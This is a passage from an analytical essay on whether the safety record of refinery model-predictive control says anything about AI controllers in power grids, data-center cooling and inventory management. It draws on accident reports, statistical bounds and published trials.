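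Better measures are possible. In Control Engineering's *Understanding the critical role of metrics for advanced process controls*, Kern proposes tracking how much the controller moves the set-points it controls, since a clamped controller can hardly move them. Boder describes a few sites that instead lock most of the limits, so operators can do little more than switch the controller on or off. This largely eliminates clamping, so the service factor roughly reflects how much the controller is actually used.

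How common clamping is remains a matter of practitioners' impressions. It matters a great deal for Containment, though, because a clamped controller adds a year of safe operation to the record for every year it is on, without testing whether operation near the limits is safe. The exposure is then much smaller than the running time. (Clamping does not guarantee a wide margin, either. An operator can pin a temperature close to its true limit as easily as far from it.)

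### Accidents while the controller is off

Many severe refinery accidents happen during startup, shutdown and other transitions between steady states. Engineers design MPC mainly to optimize steady operation, and operators often take over manually when the plant leaves a steady state.

The explosion at the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, on April 26, 2018, is a good example. *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022) describes it. The report is by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate the industry. The refinery was shutting down its catalytic cracker for a turnaround, or planned maintenance stop, and 800 to 900 people were on site. Air from the regenerator flowed into the reactor and through the unit, and two vessels exploded. Metal fragments flew as far as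 1,200 feet. Debris punctured a tank of hot asphalt, and about 17,000 barrels spread through the refinery and caught fire two hours later. Thirty-six workers sought medical attention, the damage came to about $550 million, and the city evacuated 2,507 residents.

The first of the six safety issues in the CSB report on the Superior refinery accident is the lack of safeguards for transient operation. The report examines a steam barrier in the reactor, a flow of gas to purge the main column, and the slide valves that control the movement of catalyst. Neither MPC nor APC appears in its table of contents or list of abbreviations, although the list does include the distributed control system, which runs the basic loops. The text may still mention an optimizer, but the investigators evidently did not make one a main issue. Because the accident happened during a planned shutdown, we would expect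 this whether MPC makes steady operation safer or more dangerous, so Superior, though severe, provides almost no evidence about MPC.

A more recent set of cases has a similar pattern. CSB's *Incident Reports* (2026) covers 13 accidents, four of them at oil refineries.

- At the Phillips 66 refinery in Wilmington, California, in 2021, a contract worker suffered serious burns while cutting into a pipe during a turnaround. A plugged drain had left gasoline inside.
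- At Marathon's refinery in Garyville, Louisiana, in 2022, operators restarting a unit after a turnaround left a valve open, and about 1,465 pounds per square inch of gas reached a device designed for 360. The fire cost about $54 million.
- At PBF Energy's refinery in Chalmette, Louisiana, in 2024, a new valve leaked hot oil and caused a $1.2 million fire. Its Teflon seals could withstand 450 degrees Fahrenheit, and the oil was at 650.
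- At PBF Energy's refinery in Martinez, California, in 2025, contract workers preparing a unit for a turnaround opened the wrong flange, which was connected to equipment in operation. The damage came to about $924 million.

Three of the four accidents happened during turnaround work or startup. Four is far too few to calculate a rate, and the agency's reporting rule determines which accidents it learns about. But no optimizer would have stopped the workers at Martinez from unbolting the flange.

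Total accident rates are insensitive to MPC's effect on safety because they combine accidents from transient and steady operation. In a hypothetical industry with 20 serious accidents in a decade, 15 in transient operation and 5 in steady operation, optimizers that doubled the danger of steady operation would raise the expected total from 20 to 25. Chance alone moves a count of that size up or down by four or five (the standard deviation is the square root of 20, or about 4.5), so the increase could easily be mistaken for chance. Halving the danger of steady operation would lower the expected total only to 17.5, which would be even harder to notice.

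A controller can contribute to an accident even if it was off at the time. Krebsbach and Musliner (2003), in *Plant + Control System + Human*, visited more than five refineries and spent over a week formally observing operations. They found that operators typically turn advanced process control (APC) off when something abnormal happens. Until then, the controller has been pushing the plant toward the limits of its operating range. When one of the optimizer's assumptions fails, the plant may deteriorate quickly, and the operator has to start the recovery close to those limits or already past them. An investigator who checked the controller's status at the time of the explosion would find it off, even if the operator ran out of time because the controller had left so little margin.

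Their evidence is anecdotal, and they were helping to develop a different kind of automation that they thought would do better. The mechanism is still plausible for emergencies that begin in steady operation, but it fits Superior poorly because the shutdown there was planned and had been under way for hours.

Automatic control may also weaken operators' skills over time. A practitioner quoted in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* says that operators "easily and quickly lose the feeling" for how far to move the plant's set-points once MPC is out of service. Kern also worries about operators who have forgotten, or never learned, how to run their unit without the controller. If they are right, years of automatic control contributed to some accidents that happened under manual control, and a record of the controller's status on the day of the accident would not show this.

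### What accident reports record

Since 2020, a federal rule has required owners to notify the CSB of serious accidental releases, generally within eight hours. According to CSB's *Reporting of Accidental Releases* (2024), the duty applies when somebody dies or has to stay in hospital, or when property damage reaches $1 million. The report must give the following, as far as it applies:

- the owner, the person reporting and the location
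- the approximate time and a brief description
- whether there was a fire, explosion, death, serious injury or property damage
- the substances released and, if known, the amount
- the number of deaths and serious injuries, if known, and the estimated damage
- any evacuation of the public or others, with its size

The status of an optimizing controller is not on the list, and neither is the plant's operating mode. An owner could mention either in the brief description, but the rule does not ask for it. (An owner who has already reported to the National Response Center can simply send the CSB the reference number. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration also have rules of their own.)

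The thresholds exclude most of the events that would first show an effect of MPC. Suppose a unit runs closer to its limits and its automatic trip acts six times a year instead of twice. If the trip works every time, no release occurs and the owner has nothing to report to the CSB. The plant's logs may show the change clearly, but a national accident record will not show it until a trip fails.

Investigations go further than these first reports, but sometimes only slightly. The CSB volume of 2026 covers 13 accidents in 31 pages, and for all four refinery cases the agency based its finding of probable cause on the company's own investigation. None of the four entries mentions MPC or APC. The probable causes are close to the physical event: a pipe not properly drained, equipment not isolated, a valve with the wrong seals, and a flange that should have stayed shut. The Superior report runs to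 almost 200 pages and covers training, procedures and the industry's guidance, so a full investigation could in principle examine an optimizer too, if investigators had a reason to.

Even with a reason, the analysis would be difficult. Krebsbach and Musliner describe an incident on a catalytic cracker in which a faulty blower cut the air supply by half. The temperature fell, and a basic control loop responded as if the unit needed more hot catalyst, which made things worse. The official procedure told the operator to enter an abnormally low temperature target to fool the loop. No MPC was at fault. But suppose an optimizer had been holding the same unit at its limits when the blower failed, and the unit had then caught fire. Investigators would easily identify the blower as a cause. To identify the optimizer as another, they would have to work out whether the unit would have survived the loss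 of air at a less profitable operating point.

According to Control Engineering, so many things affect a plant's temperatures and product qualities in ordinary operation that it is practically impossible to isolate the contribution of APC from those variables alone. If engineers cannot isolate it in a temperature they measure every minute, they will find it even harder to isolate in a rare explosion. Shook reports that diagnosing a large MPC application that merely performs badly can take days or weeks.

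Attribution can also go wrong in the other direction. *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* (2013), a chemical engineering conference abstract, describes plants where people "unfairly blamed" APC for an incident and disabled it. Such blame may not reach any official record, so the two kinds of error need not cancel out.

Researchers could avoid much of this difficulty by comparing accident or near-miss rates on units that use MPC with rates on similar units that do not. The articles by Shook, Kern and Boder discuss uptime, limits and profit, but they contain no such comparison. The closest they come to safety evidence is on availability, the share of time a plant is able to run. *Good Process Control Improves Plant Availability and Reliability* (2017) puts the gain from good control at 1–5%. Steadier control could improve safety indirectly if it prevents unplanned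 shutdowns and the restarts that follow them, because plants would then spend less time in transient operation. This is probably the best argument that MPC has made refineries safer, but it does not rest on measured accident rates.

### What would zero accidents prove?

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that nobody has ever identified a serious accident to which MPC contributed. This is an assumption and not a finding. Statisticians have a simple rule for such cases. If accidents happen independently at a rate of r per controller-year, the chance of seeing none in N controller-years is e^(−rN). That chance falls to 5% when rN is about 3. After N controller-years without an accident, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that

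r < 3 / N

If no accidents occurred, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the accident rate at 3 divided by the number of controller-years. The survey gives no running times, so the calculation must also assume one. If each of the 4,600 applications ran for ten years, the total is 46,000 controller-years and the upper bound is 6.5 accidents per 100,000 controller-years. A refinery with 20 controllers could then expect at most about one such accident in 770 years.

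Suppose investigators recognize only a share p of the accidents to which MPC contributes. The zero then applies only to recognized accidents, which happen at the rate pr, so the bound on r becomes 3 / (pN). If investigators recognize one accident in ten, the bound is ten times higher. If, in addition, only 35% of the controllers were working, as Shook's last two groups suggest, N falls to 16,100.

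| Assumptions | Controller-years that count | Accidents recognized | Upper bound per 100,000 controller-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every controller works, every accident is recognized | 46,000 | All | 6.5 |
| Every controller works | 46,000 | 1 in 10 | 65 |
| Only 35% of controllers work | 16,100 | 1 in 10 | 186 |

The last figure is about 1.9 per 1,000 controller-years, almost 29 times the first. At that rate, the working controllers could have had 30 accidents over the ten years. People would have recognized about three of them on average, and there would still have been a 5% chance of recognizing none.

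Some of the inputs are too pessimistic. The 35% working share excludes the time that failed controllers ran before they failed. If the 25% that failed within months ran for half a year each, and the next 40% ran for a full three years, the working share rises to about 48% and the bound falls to 1.4 per 1,000. Including the controllers that ExxonMobil, DuPont and others built for themselves, and the years of operation since, would lower it further. However, only about two-thirds of the classified applications were in refineries, and restricting the calculation to them raises every bound by about half. Clamped controllers would raise the bounds again, but we can't estimate by how much without knowing how common they are.

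The figure of 1.9 per 1,000 is an upper bound, so the true rate may be far lower. The calculation also leaves out any accidents that steadier control prevented.

The most uncertain number is the share of accidents that investigators recognize. The figure of one in ten is invented, and an accident database can't supply a better one if its entries omit the controller's status. More years of operation would not solve this problem. Doubling the running time halves the bound, but if the true share is one in a hundred, the bound is ten times higher than in the last row of the table. Adding a line for the controller's status to the accident form would improve the evidence more than another decade of operation without it. Given what Krebsbach and Musliner saw, a useful entry would also cover the hours before the accident.

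### Is disuse a point in the record's favor?

Someone reassured by the refinery record can reply that if operators switch off or clamp the controllers they distrust, the failure figures are evidence of Restraint. On this view, refineries did not need every optimizer to be safe, because people on shift removed the bad ones before they could do harm. A 35% survival rate would then show that operators were removing bad controllers, and it would be more worrying if every controller had stayed on for ten years.

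Some of the evidence is consistent with the idea that operators who adjust or turn off a controller may have noticed a real danger that its model leaves out. The first specific reason Boder lists for operators turning controllers off is that the controller lacks a constraint they consider important. The Oil & Gas Journal article also says that operators quickly adjust or shut off a controller that pushes against constraints they find illogical or don't understand.

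Most of Boder's other reasons have little to do with danger. A shift missed its training, or the controller was poorly tuned. The controller had so many variables that operators switched all of it off when one part gave trouble, or it didn't make their work easier. Some operators preferred to run the unit themselves, as some drivers dislike cruise control. Forbes and colleagues add that an operator who does not understand a move may turn the controller off for the rest of the shift, even when the move was correct. They also describe operators who do the opposite and hand all responsibility to the controller, which is not restraint.

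The reply therefore depends on whether operators are more likely to switch off dangerous controllers than harmless ones, which the overall failure rate doesn't show. Suppose that 10% of controllers are dangerous and that plants abandon 65% of all controllers. If they abandon dangerous and harmless ones at the same rate, 10% of the survivors are still dangerous. If they instead abandon 95% of the dangerous ones and about 62% of the rest, the total is still 65%, but only 1.4% of the survivors are dangerous. Shook's figures would be the same in both cases, even though only in the second does abandonment filter out dangerous controllers.

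Even if the filter worked, many of the safe years come from optimizers that operators could overrule and often did. Those years are therefore weaker evidence about an optimizer that runs at its limits for a decade.

Plants may already have the data needed to test the reply. Control Engineering recommends using operator console logs to count how often operators intervene in each control loop, to find controllers that are working poorly. The same logs could show what the plant was doing just before someone switched a controller off or narrowed its limits. If those moments cluster around rising temperatures and pressures, the operators were probably responding to danger, whereas training or habit is the more likely explanation if they cluster around shift changes.

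## What does AI control today in grids, data centers and logistics, and with what results?

A refinery's MPC moves its set-points about once a minute, and nobody approves the individual moves. Much of the AI now used in power grids and warehouses has less authority. An advisory system produces a forecast, a ranking or a recommendation, and nothing changes until a person acts on it. A target-setting system produces a number, such as the output of a power station or the size of an order, which other controls or people routinely carry out. A closed-loop system measures the effect of its last move and makes the next one by itself. These categories overlap, since advice that everybody follows amounts to a target. But Pull and Containment are claims about plants where an optimizer moves the operating points, so evidence from a system that only advises cannot directly confirm or refute either.

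### Grids: mostly advice

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of California's grid and oversees reliability for much of the western United States. Anyone who wants to take a power station or transmission line out of service for maintenance has to ask CAISO first. According to Salah Khuhro in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, CAISO receives more than 500 new requests for generation outages and 200 for transmission outages every day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, which built CAISO's AI system, so this is a vendor's account.

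The system uses several software agents based on language models. One prepares a nightly report that compares the next day's requests with past outages and flags anomalies. Another answers questions about operating procedures and cites the relevant passages, while a third monitors critical outages and raises an alert when conditions change. The platform analyzes more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, or about one a second. The analysts' 40 hours for 700 requests average about three and a half minutes per request. The two speeds measure different work, because the agents prepare the review and the human reviewers keep final authority.

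Khuhro gives no figure for the hours saved or for errors caught or missed. During the 2025 pilot, Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reported that review time would be the first measure of success, and that CAISO was still working out how long a review took without the agents. When Khuhro's panel was asked how to test for critical events that a model misses, it named human reviewers, among its answers, as a second line of defense. The agents' flags weaken that defense, because a reviewer who starts the day with a list of flagged requests will probably spend less time on the others, which include the agents' misses. The reviewer would therefore not be an independent layer by the AIChE definition.

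ERCOT, which runs the grid in most of Texas, uses machine learning mainly for forecasting. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes tools that predict how much energy the state's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. ERCOT retrains the models every day on the previous 240 hours of data, which is one way to avoid the loss of accuracy over time in a fixed model. In a typical week, the forecast of flexible demand was off by 6.6% on average, but by 16% between 4 and 7 p.m., when accuracy matters most.

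ERCOT listed real-time optimization only as a potential use of AI, and called its own adoption of AI slow, partly because the results are hard to explain. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT is now working with MIT on machine learning. The article is about interconnection planning, or deciding how new power stations and large customers can join the grid, which happens long before anyone operates the equipment.

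The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, already has an optimizer in its control room, a conventional program called security-constrained economic dispatch. About every five minutes, it recalculates how much each power station should produce to keep costs as low as the limits of the transmission lines allow. This program long predates the AI tools and resembles the refinery's optimizers far more closely than they do. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from faulty input data to this program, and that some could go unnoticed for more than six months. A learned forecast fed into the program would therefore influence power stations directly, even if everyone considered it advice.

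AI on the grid probably comes closest to setting targets in commercial dispatch. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reports savings of $20 million from dispatch optimization and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting at two American power companies. The savings figures don't show whether an operator has to approve each schedule, which determines whether such a tool advises or sets targets. Other grid uses are more modest. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) describes setting maintenance priorities and forecasting demand, and reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use.

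The US government's Genesis Mission aims to speed up science and engineering with AI. For the grid, the Department of Energy (DOE) has set a goal of making planning and operating decisions 20 to 100 times faster. As part of the program, Brookhaven Lab leads a three-year, $14.2 million project to build a model that can simulate a billion grid scenarios in 24 hours. In POWER Magazine's *The Genesis Mission*, the program's director, Dario Gil, gives an example of the planning work involved. Planners in Texas might want to test more than 1,000 places to connect new equipment against 4,000 possible failures, under ten daily patterns of demand in five-minute steps. With 288 steps in a day, that makes over 11 billion calculations. Gil said they would take 20 years by conventional methods, and that his team expects to need two months.

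Another model from the same research community already has published results. Brookhaven Lab's *From Vision to Reality* describes GENCO, a neural network that estimates voltages and power flows across a grid. It is up to 30 times faster than a standard solver at calculating flows. At finding the cheapest settings for the generators it is up to 85 times faster, and its answers cost at most 0.3% more than the optimum. The developers tested it on a year of operating data from Hydro-Québec's 1,200-node network. They do not offer it as a replacement for the tools in real-time operation, and recommend a division of labor:

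1. GENCO evaluates most of the scenarios.
2. Automatic checks test whether each answer conserves power and stays within the limits.
3. A classical solver recalculates the suspect and critical cases.

The value of this arrangement depends on which cases count as critical. If GENCO predicts that a line will run at 97% of its capacity and the prediction can be off by four points, the line may be overloaded. The check therefore also has to include cases predicted to fall slightly below the limit. This margin is the same kind of back-off used in controlling a furnace.

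Other Genesis projects come closer to grid operations but still do not control the grid. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports funding for tools that support operators in real time. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory leads a project on decisions in power system planning and operation, but it describes the purpose of this first round of awards as designing and testing research workflows (PNNL, 2026). *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid*, from NLR, another national laboratory, keeps detailed simulation and human review as part of the validation.

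The refinery comparison is mostly premature for these systems. Restraint, for example, is easy when a utility can ignore the AI and have an analyst do the work by hand. It will get harder if the utility stops employing enough analysts.

### Learned controllers on simulated grids

Researchers have gone further in simulation, where a blackout harms no one. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (Ergür, Lindberg and Miller, 2026) notes in a review of earlier work that practical use remains difficult because a grid controller has to perform well in rare but critical emergencies.

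*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested this weakness on a simulated 14-node grid. Each run lasted up to 200 steps and ended early if the grid collapsed. The plain controller chose its actions directly. A second version added a safety filter, which simulated each proposed action one step ahead and blocked it if any line would exceed its limit. The third combined the filter with a two-level controller whose upper level chose broader goals. Malik then repeated the tests with a line forced out of service.

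| Controller | Condition | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Normal | 164 | 92% |
| Plain with filter | Normal | 188 | 89% |
| Plain | Line forced out | 50 | 121% |
| Plain with filter | Line forced out | 158 | 114% |
| Two-level with filter | Line forced out | 200 | 85% |

Losing one line cut the plain controller's survival by more than two-thirds. The filter helped considerably, but it intervened about 24 times per run with the plain controller, compared with once every four runs with the two-level version. Malik says the filter guarantees feasible actions, but peak line loads under the filtered plain controller still averaged 14% over their limits. One explanation is that the filter replaces a vetoed action with doing nothing, which may also be unsafe after a line has failed. MPC has the same difficulty when a disturbance leaves no plan that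 satisfies every limit.

These results are weak evidence. On a much larger simulated grid, the plain controller also survived all 200 steps, with a peak loading of 88% against 87% for the full system. This does not fit Malik's conclusion that plain reinforcement learning is insufficient. The paper is also careless. It contains a leftover instruction to replace the figures and describes the large grid in two incompatible ways. Still, one would expect a controller trained mostly on ordinary conditions to perform well in them and poorly after a sudden change. Refineries deal with the same problem by having an operator take over, but these simulations had no operator.

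### Data-center cooling

Data center cooling is the closest match to a refinery's MPC outside chemical plants, where companies have also tried learned controllers. A cooling plant's chillers, pumps and fans have set-points, and the aim is to use as little electricity as possible while keeping the servers below a maximum temperature. Because cooling uses electricity, the allowed temperature that requires the least of it is often close to the maximum, so Pull should apply.

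Google's AI for data center cooling at first recommended changes rather than making them itself. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Richard Evans and Jim Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on years of sensor data from Google's sites. One set of networks predicted energy efficiency, and others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that recommended changes would stay within operating limits. In a live test, the energy used for cooling fell by 40%.

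Two years later Google let the AI control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Chris Gamble and Jim Gao, 2018) explains that every five minutes the AI took a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of different combinations of actions, and chose the combination that used the least energy within the safety constraints. It discarded actions whose effects it could not predict with enough confidence. The local control system checked the AI's instructions against the operators' limits before carrying them out. Operators could leave AI control at any time and return the plant to its ordinary rules. Energy savings averaged about 30%, up from 12% when the system started some months earlier.

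Gamble and Gao also wrote that Google had deliberately confined the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, and had accepted smaller savings. An owner who limits Pull this way chooses to keep some margin. The owner can widen the range later, and each widening will look like an improvement in the energy figures.

A separate Google experiment is even closer to refinery practice, since its controller was MPC in name as well as method. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Nevena Lazic, Tyler Lu and colleagues (2018) regulated the temperature and airflow on a server floor by adjusting fans and water valves. They varied the controls at random within a restricted range for a few hours, fitted a simple linear model to the results, and used the model to plan each move. Refinery engineers had been building models from tests on running plants for decades. The new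 controller kept conditions within bounds and ran the floor more efficiently than the existing basic loops. Lazic and colleagues presented it as reinforcement learning, so the label "AI" is a poor guide to how much a new controller differs from those in the refinery record.

More recent results are smaller than Google's first ones but often better documented. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Jerry Luo, Cosmin Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% from learned control at two commercial sites. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that a pilot at Meta cut supply-fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4%. Xianyuan Zhan, Xiangyu Zhu and colleagues trained a controller on past operating data and gave it closed-loop control of air-cooling units in a working data center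 (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Over 2,000 hours of experiments, the cooling system used 14–21% less energy without violating any safety or operating constraint.

Zero violations in 2,000 hours is encouraging, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,000 hours, or about 13 a year, if violations occur independently. As with the furnace, the danger of a violation depends on the margin beyond the limit, which energy savings do not measure. Two thousand hours is also less than three months, and by Shook's figures many refinery controllers failed only in their second or third year.

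Data centers could supply much better evidence than this. A company with many similar server halls can run some with the learned controller and some without, or alternate between the two in one hall, and record energy use, temperatures and equipment failures. The published trials provide some evidence on energy use, but they are too short to measure the rate of serious failures.

### Inventory and warehouses

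The operating margin in logistics is often a pile of goods. A warehouse holds safety stock, the extra units that cover unexpectedly high demand until the next delivery, and the usual formula for it has the same form as the furnace's back-off:

safety stock = 1.645 × standard deviation of demand between deliveries

With this much stock, the warehouse runs out before 5% of deliveries. Suppose that forecast errors have a standard deviation of 20 units, so the warehouse holds 33 extra units. A better model halves the errors, and the company cuts the safety stock to 16. The rate of shortages stays at 5% in normal times. If something that the model does not cover then raises demand by 30 units, the chance of running out is about 44% with the old stock and 91% with the new one. Pull therefore needs no pipes or furnaces. The consequences are different, though, since running out usually means a lost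 sale. (A hospital that runs out of a drug is another matter.)

Amazon has tested a neural network that decides how much stock to order. In *Deep Inventory Management*, Dhruv Madeka, Kari Torkkola and colleagues (2022) trained the network in a simulator built from the company's historical data, then compared it with a conventional method on real products. Products managed by the network needed about 12% less inventory, with no statistically significant loss of revenue. The revenue figure matters because a company can always cut stock by letting customers go without. *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning*, by Meng Qi, Yuanyuan Shi and colleagues (2023), reports that a similar field experiment at the Chinese retailer JD.com lowered the costs of both holding stock and running out of it.

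Such trials have a comparison group, which the refinery record lacks. A retailer that sells thousands of products can assign some to the new method and leave the rest alone. This works well for ordinary variation in demand but less well for a closed port or a pandemic, which affects every product at once, so a trial of 10,000 products contains at most one such event.

*AI vs. Human Buyers* (Jiaxi Liu, Shuyi Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes an ordering system at the Chinese company Alibaba. Human buyers could previously ignore the algorithm's recommended orders, but under the new system the algorithm's decision was final. It reduced both shortages and stock levels compared with the human buyers. During China's pandemic lockdowns, the buyers ordered in panic, which sent exaggerated swings in demand up the supply chain, while the algorithm used current data and dampened them. This counts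 against a simple version of Restraint, the view that people make a system safer by overriding its optimizer.

Warehouse robots are closer to physical control. In July 2025, Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot, along with DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the robots' movements. It put the improvement in their travel time at 10%. Travel time measures productivity and provides little information about the people who work at the stations the robots supply.

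*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiran Ravindran, compares injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Severe injuries were about 40% lower in the warehouses with robots, but less severe injuries were about 77% higher. The researchers suggest that robots took over some of the dangerous work, while the remaining jobs became faster and more repetitive. The study covered robots in general, not the software that coordinates them. But if the researchers are right, Amazon used part of the gain from robots to speed up the work, and this contributed to workers' injuries. A trial that measured only cost, or only severe injuries, would have missed the rise in less severe ones.

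### The grid's own record

Grids, data centers and logistics have records of their own, which it makes sense to consult before relying on refineries. Grids have the best by far, because American utilities have reported large blackouts, with their sizes, since the 1980s. Logistics has decades of research on the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in sales tend to grow into large swings in orders further up the supply chain. Data-center owners answer surveys about their outages, but taking part is voluntary.

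Benjamin Carreras, David Newman and colleagues (2004) analyzed 15 years of these reports in *Evidence for self-organized criticality in a time series of electric power system blackouts*. They found that large blackouts are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. The sizes roughly follow a power law, in which the frequency falls by a constant factor each time the size grows tenfold. In a hypothetical grid, ten blackouts a year exceed 100 megawatts, one a year exceeds 1,000, and one a decade exceeds 10,000. Nearly all of these blackouts are small, but those between 10,000 and 100,000 megawatts would cut off as much power in total over the long run as those between 100 and 1,000, despite happening a hundredth as often.

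Ian Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007) offered an explanation in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*. Their model of a grid works on two time scales:

1. Demand grows slowly, by a little under 2% a year, and fluctuates from day to day.
2. Each day a line may fail at random. A linear program then finds new outputs for the power stations within the limits of the remaining lines, and cuts off some customers if it has to.
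3. Lines that are now running at their limits may fail too, which forces another recalculation. The cascade continues until no more lines fail.
4. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the lines that were involved, and demand keeps growing.

In the model, growing demand reduces a grid's margin until blackouts become frequent, and the repairs that follow restore some of it. Whether the grid starts with plenty of margin or too little, it settles near a critical point, even though nobody in the model is reckless. Near that point, a single failure can stay small or spread across the whole grid, and the resulting blackouts have the heavy-tailed sizes found in the data. This closely resembles Rasmussen's migration toward the boundary, except that the model includes repairs that move the grid away from it.

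Dobson and colleagues found that some ways of suppressing small blackouts could eventually increase the risk of large ones. Small blackouts show where the grid is weak and prompt upgrades, so a system that prevents them without adding capacity also removes the pressure to upgrade. An AI tool that helped operators get through more evenings when the grid has little spare capacity could have this effect even if all its advice were correct.

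The heavy tail itself has held up fairly well, though how far to trust the explanation is a separate question. In *Large blackouts in North America* (2009), Paul Hines, Jay Apt and Sarosh Talukdar confirmed the heavy tail with data from 1984 to 2006. They also found that large blackouts had not become less frequent, even after allowing for growth in demand and population. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2009), Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman found that a power law fitted data on 211 American blackouts well, but they could not exclude other heavy-tailed curves. There are too few very large blackouts to determine the exact shape.

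The cause of the tail is less certain. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) points out that city sizes also follow a power law. A failure that cuts off a city produces a blackout as large as the city's demand, so the heavy tail in blackout sizes could come from the distribution of city sizes. The paper supports this argument with simulations, including one of the German transmission grid. If so, the tail is not evidence that growing demand has used up the margin, although the margin may still have shrunk.

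In *Validating OPA with WECC data*, Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2013) tested their own model on a 1,553-node representation of the western North American grid and reported reasonable agreement with the blackouts observed there. But both explanations predict a heavy tail in blackout sizes, so agreement on sizes does little to distinguish them. A better test would measure the lines' spare capacity over many years and check whether it shrinks between blackouts and recovers after them.

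The grid record is still the better guide for grids in one respect, because it provides a baseline from before AI, with a size for every reported event. The refineries have nothing comparable for their controllers. However, the heavy tail makes the baseline slow to use. On the illustrative figures above, a grid whose risk had not changed would have a 37% chance of going a decade without a blackout over 10,000 megawatts. If an AI dispatcher halved the number of small blackouts, its owners could demonstrate the improvement within a few years, but they would need several decades to find out whether large blackouts had become more frequent.

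## Did well-understood physics and slow processes keep refinery control safe?

Containment is the claim that running refineries nearer their limits did not visibly raise accident rates. We can't tell which other systems share it without knowing what caused it. One common explanation, that refiners know the physics and chemistry of their plants and so their controllers' predictions rest on laws of nature, is largely mistaken about how refinery controllers work. Another, that refinery processes are slow enough for people to correct a controller that goes wrong, holds for only some layers of control. If either were the whole explanation, the record would offer little comfort about a learned controller on a fast system.

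### Models fitted to the plant

Most refinery MPC relies on empirical models, which engineers fit to plant data rather than derive from physics or chemistry. Qin and Badgwell found that linear models of this kind accounted for the majority of MPC applications, and they attribute this mainly to economics. Aerospace engineers can afford to build accurate models from physical laws, but refinery units differ so much from one another that a first-principles model of a single unit seldom repays its cost.

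Engineers experiment on the plant instead. They step each set-point or valve up and down 8 to 15 times, far enough for the response to stand out clearly from the noise, and record how the measurements change. The test runs day and night for 5 to 15 days. Operators may intervene to avoid a critical situation but may not make coordinated moves. If they cut the feed every time they opened the steam valve, nobody could tell which had changed the temperature. A plant test is therefore a case of "do" in Pearl and Bareinboim's notation.

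The resulting model is little more than a table of responses. It might show that an extra tonne of steam an hour raises a temperature by half a degree after ten minutes and by two degrees once the column settles. A typical response consists of 30 to 120 such numbers, and none of them represents boiling points or heat. Qin and Badgwell warn that such a model mainly interpolates between its data points and cannot generally predict what happens outside the tested range.

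Two of the industrial MPC products in the survey already used neural networks, and the networks' weakness was known. Outside the range of its training data, a common type of network predicts that further moves have no effect. One vendor's controller therefore calculated a confidence index while it ran and gradually switched off the network's contribution when the index fell, leaving only a linear model.

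The refinery record is therefore mostly a record of fitted models, which makes it more relevant to learned controllers than the usual description suggests. But an engineer can read through a refinery model's table of step responses and notice that one has the wrong sign, and the data come from deliberate experiments. Newer products differ on both points. *AI optimisation in closed-loop control* (Tan, 2026) describes neural models trained on years of ordinary plant history, with a reinforcement-learning agent that uses them to choose new set-points every few minutes. (Tan works for Imubit, which sells the system to refineries.) Operators had reasons for what they did, so plant history contains coordinated moves that a plant test forbids. A model trained on it can learn that two things happen together without learning which one causes the other.

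### Where first-principles models enter

Physics is more important in the work around the controller. For example, engineers at the Petronas refinery in Melaka, Malaysia, already had a first-principles model of the crude distillation unit, built to find out how to relieve the unit's bottlenecks. *The importance of first-principles, model-based steady-state gain calculations* (Tran, Varvarezos and Nasir, 2005) describes how the project team adapted this model to estimate product quality for a new MPC system.

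The refinery needed estimates because its laboratory was slow. Results arrived four hours late and four hours apart, while the controllers acted every minute. Just before a new result came in, the latest one described the product from eight hours, or 480 control cycles, earlier. The adapted model had more than 100,000 variables and equations, covering heat, mass and the boiling of mixtures on each tray of the column. The team used it to derive formulas that estimated 13 product qualities from current plant measurements. The rest of the controllers' model still came from plant tests. The team ran a second test because the first suggested that more data was needed.

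Tran and colleagues, two of whom worked for the vendor AspenTech, argue that empirical estimates become erratic when a refinery switches to an unfamiliar crude, because its past data include nothing similar. A first-principles model can still make predictions because it takes the crude's properties as an input, but this helps only if somebody knows those properties. In the team's base case, most predicted temperatures and flows came within a few percent of the plant's. But for the heaviest product, the model predicted a pour point (the lowest temperature at which an oil still flows) of 27 degrees Celsius, while the measured value was about 41. The physical laws in the model were correct, but nobody had pour-point data for one of the streams feeding the unit. The team also used each new laboratory result to correct the estimates.

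### How models go wrong and what feedback corrects

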